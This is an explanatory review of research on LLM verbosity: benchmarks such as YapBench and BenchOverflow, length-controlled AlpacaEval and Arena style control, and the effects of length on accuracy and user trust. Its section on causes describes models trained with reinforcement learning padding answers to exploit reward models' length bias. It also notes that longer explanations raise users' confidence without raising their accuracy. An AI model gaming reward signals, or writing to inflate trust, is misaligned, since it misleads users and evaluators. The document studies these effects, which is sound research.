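Comparing the two measures also casts doubt on whether ΔK counts new information. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest ΔK, but also the highest average F1@K, at 0.87. Even with perfect recall, that score requires a precision of at least about 0.77. If a reference had 10 facts and Haiku's answer made 27 statements, the reference would have to support about 21 of them. This is possible only if many of the statements split or repeat the same facts, or if the judge model accepts statements too easily. In either case, much of Haiku's surplus may not be additional information.

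The splitting introduces another error. Majithia and colleagues found that the model usually produced two or three more statements than human annotators did. They argue that the error cancels out because the same model splits both the answer and the reference. This is true if the model adds the same number of statements to each. But if it adds 30% to both counts, an answer with 20 statements and a reference with 10 are counted as having 26 and 13, and ΔK rises from 10 to 13.

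Human review of the references was limited to three people checking a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs twice. The standard for a sufficient answer is therefore mostly a language model's judgement of what a particular person needs from a government page.

YapBench and ΔK rank the same 11 models very differently, though the model versions may differ between the two studies. The correlation between the rankings is about −0.25. If both measured one general tendency to write too much, it should be clearly positive.

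| Model | YapIndex (characters) | ΔK (facts) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.3 | +14.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | +14.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 333.2 | +16.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 339.3 | +5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 725.3 | +6.6 |

GPT-5.2 is among the most concise models when a user wants one fact or one command, but it adds many statements when it answers questions about public services. Some of the difference between the results may also come from the units used, since Qwen3-32B could be using many words for few facts. A developer choosing a concise model should test it on the kind of question its users will ask.

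### Answers that reach a length limit

*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) measures extremely long answers. Each model can write up to 5,000 tokens, and the paper reports the cap-saturation rate, the share of answers that reach a threshold of 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 tokens. If 60 of 400 answers reach the 5,000-token limit, the rate at that threshold is 15%.

Researchers tested nine models on nine types of prompt, using 100 prompts of each type and running each prompt four times. Most of the prompts ask for a great deal of text, such as 1,200 trivia questions or a poem that never ends. A model that writes 1,200 trivia questions has done what the user asked, so its answer is long without being verbose. The rate is more useful for estimating how easily a user could run up a company's computing bill than for measuring verbosity.

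Feiglin and colleagues describe answers that began with an apology that the full task would take too long and a promise of a short version, but then ran to several thousand tokens.

For comparison, Feiglin and colleagues also used 100 ordinary prompts from a public collection of conversations with assistants. GPT-5 averaged 1,933 tokens per answer and Claude Sonnet 310, though an LLM judge found that both fully answered at least 90% of the prompts. These token counts came from the providers, and OpenAI's count includes hidden reasoning, so the sixfold gap doesn't measure the difference in visible text. GPT-5's low YapBench score on factual questions suggests that users saw much less than 1,933 tokens.

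Across repeated runs of the same prompt, most models wrote answers of similar length. But for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-8B and two Llama models, the length of some answers varied by more than 1,000 tokens. One answer per prompt may not be enough to judge such a model.

### Ratings and compression

People can also rate length directly. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of human ratings, uses a scale from 0 (succinct) to 4 (verbose). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses nearly the same instructions but a scale from 1 to 5. Raters take the prompt into account, so two answers of equal length can receive different ratings. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while "yes" with a restatement and an explanation is verbose.

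This works for questions that have no single reference answer, but each rater has to decide what was sufficient. A high rating is not necessarily a criticism. Under the instructions, an answer counts as verbose even when its length comes from "rich and insightful detail", and a wrong answer can be succinct. Neither scale has a rating for an answer that is too short to be useful.

A scale could instead run from 0 for far too short to 4 for far too long, with 2 for the right length. A model whose answers were far too short half the time and far too long the other half would still average 2, so the average distance from 2 would be more informative.

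*ConCISE* (Borisov et al., 2025) measures redundancy by how much an answer can be shortened. A model compresses the answer in several ways, and a judge model checks that the meaning and names are preserved. The method needs no reference answer or human raters.

This method detects wordy phrasing better than unnecessary content, because the compressed version must keep the full meaning of the original answer, including anything the user didn't ask for. If a model answers "Jupiter" and adds the planet's diameter, the compressed version has to keep the diameter. A wrong answer of one or two words would again score well, since there is almost nothing to remove.

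### Are answers getting longer?

Newer models write slightly more excess text on YapBench's easy prompts, but the trend is weak. Borisov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between release date and YapIndex among 57 models. Release date therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variation in YapIndex, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong more than one time in ten.

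Among OpenAI's main models, the YapIndex rose from 51 for GPT-4 to 253 for GPT-4 Turbo, then fell to 167 for GPT-4o, 101 for GPT-5 and 87 for GPT-5.2.

The growth is much clearer on difficult questions. The research group Epoch AI has published average output lengths on science and mathematics tests for models released between June 2023 and April 2025. The table shows some of its results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For models marked "reasoning", the count includes reasoning tokens.

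| Model | Release | Average output tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 216 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 version | 726 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 797 | 67% |
| o3 (reasoning) | April 2025 | 7,607 | 82% |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 200 | 35% |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 432 | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 version | 354 | 55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 591 | 66% |
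| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | February 2025 | 13,013 | 77% |

Without reasoning, output length roughly tripled from Claude 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly quadrupled from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. Turning on reasoning multiplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output by 22. If a chart combined reasoning and non-reasoning models, most of the rise in length would be due to reasoning.

Even the increase in output length among models without a separate reasoning stage is poor evidence of growing verbosity, because these models often work through hard problems in the answer itself, and the newer ones also got more questions right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception, as it wrote less than Claude 3 Opus and scored higher.

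Counting reasoning tokens separately from answer tokens can greatly change a length comparison. On one dataset, Poddar and colleagues found that two reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1 averaged 586 and 669 tokens, about four times the 152 from Gemma 2 9B, which has no reasoning stage. But reasoning made up 65% and 74% of those tokens, so the answers themselves averaged about 206 and 175 tokens, not much longer than Gemma's.

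Borisov and colleagues maintain a live leaderboard for new models, but the scores in their paper end with releases from December 2025, such as GPT-5.2, so they exclude newer models such as Opus 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

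## Why do models write long answers?

The most common explanation for long answers is that human raters tend to prefer them. Developers have raters pick the better of two answers, then use these choices to train a reward model, which scores any answer by predicting what people would think of it. If the reward model learns the raters' preference for length, it gives longer answers higher scores. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers. Writing more is an easy way to raise the score, so a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

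### Early experiments

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation on Llama-7B, a small open model, using three datasets of paired answers in which one answer was marked as preferred. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. RLCD had no human judges. A language model wrote one answer to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful, and the one meant to be helpful counted as preferred.

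| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | Average tokens before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

For the last column, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers of similar length and compared the scores before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. That result is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were similar in length. When they kept the model closer to its starting point, 15% of the increase in score was not due to length.

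The amplification is clearest in WebGPT, where raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the trained model's answers more than doubled in length. Singhal and colleagues trace this mainly to the reward model, whose scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward model learned little from most pairs of answers, and its confident predictions mostly scored the longer answer higher, even where the raters had chosen the shorter one.

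They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On WebGPT, an LLM judge preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. On the other two datasets, training on length alone did one percentage point better than ordinary training.

Preference training may have taught these models more than length. The length-only WebGPT model averaged 118 tokens, just 18 more than before training. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the length-only training also made answers more descriptive, but they didn't test this.

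The best evidence that preference data cause longer answers comes from changing the data. Removing pairs from the Stack dataset until longer answers had no advantage reduced the trained model's average answer from 257 tokens to 148. The same change had much less effect on RLCD, where the reward model still strongly favoured length. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model predicted the raters' choices hardly better than chance.

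### Some newer reward models prefer short answers

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have overcorrected for it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models on school maths questions. Each question had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

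All five reward models were biased by length, but in different directions. The oldest did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually scored a padded correct answer above an incorrect one, so it was evidently responding to length rather than correctness. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen the training data to remove the preference for long answers, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

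The direction of length bias may also depend on the task. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that every reward model it analysed favoured the longer of two short moral scenarios. The effect on accuracy was small, since the scenarios differed by only 0.3 words on average.

We therefore can't assume that the 2023 explanation applies to today's models. AI companies don't publish the reward models behind Claude or GPT, so the claim that length bias makes a model such as Opus 5 wordy is conjecture. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise than its predecessors, which suggests that developers can at least counteract the pressure toward long answers.

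### How strongly do people prefer length?

The French government runs Compar:IA, a website where users send a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 of these votes, controlling for which models wrote the answers and for formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which would give it a 52% chance in an otherwise even contest. Bold text (11.0%) and varied vocabulary (16.8%) were more strongly linked to winning.

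Extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% in comparisons of below-average length, but by only 6.3% in longer ones. Users may want a sufficient answer and care much less about anything beyond it, or they may notice extra text less when an answer is already long.

The answers people prefer are not necessarily better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the answers people preferred to clinical questions were systematically longer than the ones they rejected, and that preference was associated with lower scores on the qualities that matter for safety.

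Longer answers tend to win in these studies, but this doesn't show that length itself sways people. A clean experiment would present the same content at two lengths, which is hard to do because extra text usually changes the content. In the original pairs in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was almost always the one designed to be better, so the researchers had a model write a longer version of the weaker answer and asked the same annotators to judge again. They warn that the new version may also have differed in quality.

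Reward models face the same problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different scoring rules can explain the same human choices. The data alone may not show whether an answer won because it was long or because it was thorough.

### LLM judges and length

LLM judges are cheaper than human raters, and developers use them to compare models and to create training data. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test, an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer.

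Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that a one-line instruction could greatly change this score. The baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise but include all necessary information, and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

The more detailed answers may have been more useful, so this experiment doesn't isolate length either. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) comes closer with experiments in which one model tried to persuade another, and the researchers replaced the persuader's reasoning with meaningless padding. More padding almost always made the persuader more successful. This is strong evidence that length alone can influence a model, although persuading a model is different from asking it to judge two answers.

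Borisov and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chiang and Lee in which GPT-4, as a judge, systematically preferred long answers, even when the long answer was wrong and the short one was right.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that text length was one of the strongest predictors of disagreement between people and each of seven LLM judges. The effect of length was nearly four times as large for the small GPT-4.1 nano as for GPT-4.1.

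### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues correct AlpacaEval with a regression, a formula fitted to the judge's past decisions. In simplified notation, it is:

```
P(model wins) = logistic(M + φ · tanh(d / s) + I)
```

- M is the model's general strength compared with the baseline.
- d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's answer, and s is the standard deviation of that difference.
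- φ ("phi") is how strongly length affects this model's chance of winning.
- I adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction.

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The tanh function keeps the length feature between −1 and 1, so a very large difference in length counts only slightly more than a large one.

After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and average over all the instructions:

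```
Length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(M + I)
```

The result is an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The example below uses two invented models and leaves out I.

| Model | M | Length term | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy | −0.8 | +0.6 | logistic(−0.2) = 45% | logistic(−0.8) = 31% |
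| Concise | −0.3 | −0.5 | logistic(−0.8) = 31% | logistic(−0.3) = 43% |

The wordy model leads by 14 points in the raw ranking and trails by 12 after the correction. The correction also reversed the order of two models on the real leaderboard in March 2024. A small Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about half as long, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

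The correction made the score much harder to manipulate. With the same instructions to be concise or detailed, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But those voters may favour length too, so the higher correlation doesn't prove that the bias is gone.

### Style control on voting sites

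Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, calculates its ratings with a Bradley-Terry model. This gives each AI model a strength, and the difference between two strengths predicts which model will win a vote. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the organisation behind the site introduced style control, which adds terms for length, headings, bold text and lists. With length alone, the formula is:

```
P(A wins) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + γ · z)
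```

Here γ ("gamma") is the effect of length. To calculate z, LMSYS divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum and then standardises the result. A 20-token difference therefore counts for more between short answers. Before standardising, it is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The strengths estimated by fitting the formula give the style-controlled ranking.

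Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of otherwise even contests. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Length may have become less dominant since then. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a small study with 795 votes, lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger coefficients than length (0.17).

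Corrections of this kind are still in use. In July 2026, Arena published both raw and style-controlled rankings for text, and Compar:IA applies style control by default. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also corrects for loading time. Arena-Hard-v2, a test scored by an LLM judge, has a built-in length control. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used this control to check its own results, and it lowered one model's score on hard prompts from 20.4 to 17.3.

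The same correction doesn't suit every task. Arena made the uncorrected ranking the default for search models in August 2025 because style affected votes on those models differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### What the corrections miss

Style control can change a ranking dramatically, but the change doesn't establish which version is right. On Compar:IA in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that such corrections generally bring rankings closer to models' abilities, although many people would find the corrected order more plausible. They compared Compar:IA's rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after controlling for formatting, and 0.64 after also controlling for length and language.

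One possible reason is that better models write longer and better-organised answers. If so, correcting ratings for length also removes some of the effect of quality. In *RSI Arena*, the correlation between a model's typical answer length and its rating fell only from 0.78 to 0.72 after style control. This could mean that the correction is incomplete or that the models with longer answers were better.

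The regression also needs each model to give both short and long answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that without this variation, the regression can't estimate the effect of length for that model. If every answer is longer than the baseline's, the result at equal length has to be extrapolated, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

Developers can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to short length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A safeguard that limits φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

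Neither method measures verbosity, which is a more basic limitation. Length control estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's, even if the baseline's answers are too long. The model's score therefore doesn't reflect whether its answers save or waste the reader's time. YapBench's short reference answers are better suited to measuring verbosity.

### When longer answers are worth more

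Longer answers may also win because they contain more of what people need. Hu and colleagues (2024), cited by Borisov and colleagues, separated how much LLM judges' preferences depended on the amount of information in an answer from how much they depended on qualities unrelated to length. Longer answers won mainly because they contained more information. This suggests that judges respond to more than word count, though it doesn't show that the user needed the information.

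*Remembered as Brief* (2026) measures what users lose when answers get shorter. It gave models a stored note that the user preferred short answers, then checked which important and optional points the answers still contained.

| Model | Median words without and with the note | Critical points kept | Optional points kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 → 152 | 96% → 89% | 61% → 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 → 144 | 94% → 87% | 57% → 41% |
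| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 → 84 | 88% → 70% | 45% → 23% |

DeepSeek's answers became 71% shorter, but the share of critical information they included fell by only 7 percentage points. Most of the removed text was therefore not critical, but some was, so a developer who wants to avoid serious omissions has a good reason to accept some unnecessary text.

Users also differ in how long they want answers to be. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, while 7% asked for a shorter one. Participants who asked for shorter answers more often also gave length less weight in their ratings. A model trained on the average rating would tend to write too much for these people, even if no rater was biased.

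In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a study of health conversations with 11 participants, people were more likely to skim long answers for the relevant parts, but they still tended to say that they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. Raters may therefore give high ratings to text they hardly read.

Models may also write long answers because a single answer often has to cover several possible meanings of a question. Of the users who ask "How do I delete a table?", half might mean a database table, 30% a table in a document and 20% one in a spreadsheet. An answer that covers only databases helps half of them, while a longer answer that covers all three helps everyone. A clarifying question could lead to a shorter and better answer, but a rater who sees only the first reply wouldn't see that answer. Training on such ratings would favour answers that cover every meaning.

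This is plausible but largely untested. If it were the main reason people prefer length, the preference should be weaker in conversations where users can ask follow-up questions. On Compar:IA, extra length raised the odds of winning by 10.9% after a single question and by 7.7% in longer conversations. The difference is in the expected direction but isn't statistically significant, and users chose whether to continue. Uncertainty about the answer may also make a model write more, which would be a reason to trust its long answers less.

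## Does extra length make answers worse?

Extra text can make an answer less accurate, as well as using more time, money and energy. The effect on accuracy is the hardest of these effects to measure, because models tend to write more when they are unsure of the answer.

### Long answers are wrong more often

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, asked 14 models questions with reference answers of one to three words and told them to answer as concisely as possible. They define a response as verbose if it could be shorter without losing meaning, and in practice they counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. They call this verbosity "verbosity compensation", comparing it to the way people hesitate when they are unsure.

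Every model gave some verbose responses on every dataset. GPT-4o did so for 29% of the questions on average, ranging from 15% on exam questions to 50% on questions about books and film scripts.

The table compares the models' average recall, which is the share of the words in the reference answer that also appear in the response.

| Source of the questions | Concise responses | Verbose responses | Gap in points |
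|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 62.8% | 42.4% | 20.3 |
| Exam questions | 65.8% | 53.1% | 12.7 |
| Books and film scripts | 39.0% | 29.7% | 9.4 |
| Thirty documents, with the answer in the middle | 54.6% | 45.3% | 9.3 |
| Questions that combine several passages | 50.5% | 41.9% | 8.7 |

Concise responses had higher recall than long ones in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. The true gap may be larger, because recall tends to favour long responses, which have more chances of a match.

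The three-token rule also catches responses whose main fault is not their length. When asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items, one model wrote "It is very large." Cutting this to "Large" would make it concise but no more useful. Another model, asked which costume some teenagers had to wear, listed three animals, apparently as alternative guesses.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models were less certain when they wrote longer responses. For three open models, they measured uncertainty by how low a probability the model gave its own words. For a closed model, they measured how much its answers varied when they asked the same question repeatedly. They suggest that when a model is uncertain, no first word is clearly the most likely, so it often picks a safe one, such as a word from the question. A sentence that begins this way usually has to continue, so the response gets longer.

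If this is right, the model's uncertainty could explain both the extra length and the errors. The invented example below shows how long answers could be wrong more often even if length had no effect on accuracy. A model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and gives long answers more often to the hard ones.

| Questions | Short answers | Correct | Long answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
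| Easy | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Hard | 40 | 16 (40%) | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| All | 120 | 88 (73%) | 80 | 42 (53%) |

Short answers appear to be about 20 points more accurate than long ones. But length makes no difference to accuracy when the questions are equally difficult, so shortening the long answers wouldn't correct any of them.

Length can still be a useful warning sign. Zhang and colleagues had a weaker model answer each question and passed the question to a stronger model if the answer was verbose. This gave better results than choosing between the two models at random at the same cost.

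### What happens when models have to be brief?

To find out whether length causes errors, researchers have to change the length and see whether accuracy changes. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) ran this test on problems where large models did unusually badly. Hakim first tested 31 models on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and reading comprehension. On 115 of these, small models (up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) did better than large ones (at least 70 billion).

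Three small and four large models then answered the 115 problems with different prompts. The brief prompt asked for mathematics solutions in under 50 words, reading comprehension answers in at most 10 words, and a letter with a one-sentence explanation for multiple-choice questions. Another prompt asked for only the answer.

| Prompt | Small models correct | Large models correct | Median length, large models |
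|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% | 197 tokens |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 78 tokens |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 57 tokens |

The large models gained 26 points from the brief prompt, while the small models lost 3. Hakim concludes that large models can often answer correctly but introduce errors by elaborating too much. The lower scores with the answer-only prompt suggest that some written reasoning helps.

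The choice of problems could explain much of this result. Hakim selected problems that the large models often got wrong with the ordinary prompt, so almost any new prompt had a good chance of helping them. The small models started at 84% and had little room to improve. Hakim didn't try the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems, where it might have made the large models worse.

The prompts also differed in whether they specified an answer format. For multiple-choice questions, the ordinary prompt contained just the question and the word "Answer", while the brief prompt told the model to reply with a letter. The scoring program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a letter, so a large model that gave the right answer in words could have lost the point. Hakim checked 200 random responses and found that the program read 98.5% of them correctly, but misreadings would probably be more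 common among the 115 problems with surprising results.

The reading questions support this explanation. Their ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the brief prompt didn't reduce the large models' disadvantage, which went from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim attributes this result to the questions requiring the model to connect several sentences, which makes elaboration useful.

The mathematics problems are better evidence that brevity helps, because the brief prompt didn't change the form of the final answer. With that prompt, the large models went from 13.1 points behind the small ones to 7.7 points ahead, but there were only 13 problems. Hakim also calls the overall effect an upper bound, partly because the four large models were especially prone to overelaborate.

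### The extra facts are less reliable

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, ran a cleaner experiment that varied only the requested word count. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, in versions of about 100 to 500 words. A program split each text into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia and, where necessary, Google results. Its verdicts matched those of human checkers on 89% of a sample of 786 facts.

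In the biographies, the share of facts that the sources supported fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. In the descriptions, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

The decline is small, but a long text also contains many more facts. If the short biography has 20 facts and the long one has 100, these rates give about 1 error in the short one and between 9 and 10 in the long one. The long biography also has about 72 more correct facts, so which one is better depends on whether the reader wants a full account or only the basics.

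Zhao and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the decline:

- **Early errors might cause later ones.** They put false details into the first sentence and let the model continue. The rest of the biography was as accurate as before.
- **A long text might confuse the model.** They varied the length of a section on the person's early life or personal life, then checked a 200-word section on the person's career. Its accuracy hardly changed.
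- **The model might run out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Covering two parts raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points.

They therefore attribute the decline mainly to the model running out of reliable knowledge about a topic. This would make padding riskier on obscure subjects, where that knowledge runs out sooner. The researchers requested the extra length, but a model that elaborates unasked would presumably have the same problem.

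*HalluScore* (2026) reports that, on difficult Arabic questions, Claude Opus gave more partly false answers than GPT-5. Claude Opus averaged about 25 words per answer, compared with about 8 for GPT-5. But models with longer answers, including Claude Opus, also had low overall rates of factual error. The models differ in many ways besides answer length, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

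### Brevity can also cause errors

Some questions need a longer answer because they contain a false assumption. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) asked 17 models questions based partly on satire and misleading forum posts. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won an election. A good answer has to say that no such plan exists, which takes more words than naming a country.

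Instructions such as "Answer the question briefly" made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation than neutral instructions did, by up to 20%. LLM judges scored the answers, and the judges' tendency to favour longer text may have exaggerated the difference.

Longer answers don't always correct false assumptions either. In one response to the question about France, a model elaborated on the false story, adding Italian police and a confidential agreement between the two countries' leaders. Asking for a short answer that still corrects false assumptions might avoid both problems, but Le Jeune and colleagues didn't test this.

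### When a correct answer comes with commentary

Extra text can also lower a model's score without making its answer wrong. Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, studied eight models in a translation competition covering eight language pairs. Some models offered several translations or explained their choice of words, usually when the source text was short and had little context. An English speaker who asks for a translation of "You're welcome to stay" might find both a formal and an informal version useful, but an automatic scoring program is designed to score only one translation.

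Briakou and colleagues recalculated the rankings after removing every source text that had led at least one model to respond this way or refuse to translate, which was less than 13% of the texts. In the automatic evaluation, Gemini 1.5 Pro was then in the top group for six of the eight languages, up from two.

Removing the commentary also changed the human evaluation, in which experts marked the errors in each German translation and a lower score was better. Gemini's score improved from 2.20 to 1.36, while GPT-4, which had almost no commentary to remove, stayed at about 1.6.

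These results overstate the effect of commentary, because the most common behaviour that Briakou and colleagues counted as verbose was refusal. A refusal leaves the user without a translation, so it may deserve a low score. Even useful commentary is a fault when another program will use the output directly, for example to subtitle a film.

### Short explanations can omit the real reason

An explanation of a model's answer is faithful if it describes what actually influenced that answer. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested how faithful the explanations of 75 models were. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. If it did, a faithful explanation should mention the inserted word.

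In one example, a text described an older man sweeping the ground while another person entered a building. Qwen 2.5 72B answered with near certainty that the text didn't establish whether the man was outdoors. Adding "greyish" before "building" led the model to answer that he was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the word "greyish".

A comprehensive explanation includes more of the words that influenced the answer than a concise one does, but also more words that made no difference. Because influential words are rare, some measures of faithfulness score concise explanations higher. On one dataset, only 1.4% of the inserted words changed Qwen's answer. The invented example below uses that rate, with 14 influential words out of 1,000.

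| Explanations | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 7 of 14 | 99 of 986 | 0.15 |
| Comprehensive | 11 of 14 | 394 of 986 | 0.09 |

The last column shows the correlation between whether a word is influential and whether the explanation mentions it. The concise explanations score better on this measure, although they omit seven influential words and the comprehensive ones omit only three. Someone investigating why a model rejected a loan application might prefer the comprehensive explanations, because leaving out a reason could hide discrimination.

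Siegel and colleagues ask each model for explanations at several lengths and calculate how well a word's mention in an explanation distinguishes influential words from the rest. The measure they propose doesn't depend on how rare influential words are. A score of 0.5 means the explanations give no information about which words mattered, and 1 is perfect. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, so a better model may reduce the need to choose between short and complete explanations.

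### What longer explanations do to readers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Extra text may therefore lead people to accept wrong answers they would otherwise have checked.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar pattern when 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61% to 63%. The experiment compared explanations with no explanation, so it doesn't show how long an explanation should be.

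Surplus text takes little time to read in one answer, but the time adds up. On YapBench, reading a typical model's surplus text would take about 11 seconds per answer. If 1,000 employees each read 20 such answers a day, they would spend about 61 hours a day on text they didn't need. The total could be lower because people skim, or higher if they check what they read. In the biography example, a careful reader of the long version would have 100 facts to check instead of 20.

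### Long reasoning on simple arithmetic

The length of a model's hidden reasoning may also affect accuracy. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 simple tasks, such as adding numbers, sorting a list and finding a median. Its benchmark, LLMThinkBench, combines accuracy and length in an Overthinking Score, where higher is better despite the name.

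```
E = 1 − (T − T_min) / (T_max − T_min)
Overthinking Score = 2 · A · E / (A + E)
```

A is the model's accuracy and T is its average number of output tokens, including reasoning. T_min and T_max are the lowest and highest averages in the study, so E is 1 for the shortest output and 0 for the longest. If the averages ranged from 100 to 7,100 tokens, a model with an average of 3,600 tokens and an accuracy of 80% would have an E of 0.5 and a score of 0.62.

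The table shows three pairs of models, each with a standard model followed by one that reasons at length.

| Model | Accuracy | Average output tokens | Overthinking Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 78.9% | 379 | 0.863 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2% | 6,066 | 0.352 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54.6% | 292 | 0.697 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 70.2% | 3,172 | 0.646 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.7% | 260 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.5% | 3,608 | 0.727 |

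Phi-4-reasoning used 16 times as many tokens as Phi-4 and got fewer answers right. Srivastava and colleagues emphasise this result, but in the other two pairs the reasoning model was more accurate. Phi-4-mini-reasoning was 16 points more accurate than its standard version, and Qwen3-14B was 23 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen3-14B is also a newer model, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

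The Overthinking Score ranks the standard model higher in all three pairs. That ranking makes sense if a wrong answer does little harm and the user has millions of questions. It would be a poor guide to choosing a model to calculate invoices, because a company would probably pay for thousands of extra tokens to avoid a mistake.

Much of the reasoning was nevertheless wasteful. On one division problem, Phi-4 reached the right answer in 47 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456 and checked its result three times. The researchers read about 5,000 responses and found that most long reasoning consisted of repeated checks, self-contradictions or irrelevant ideas. The extra text broke the problem into useful steps in about 11% of cases.

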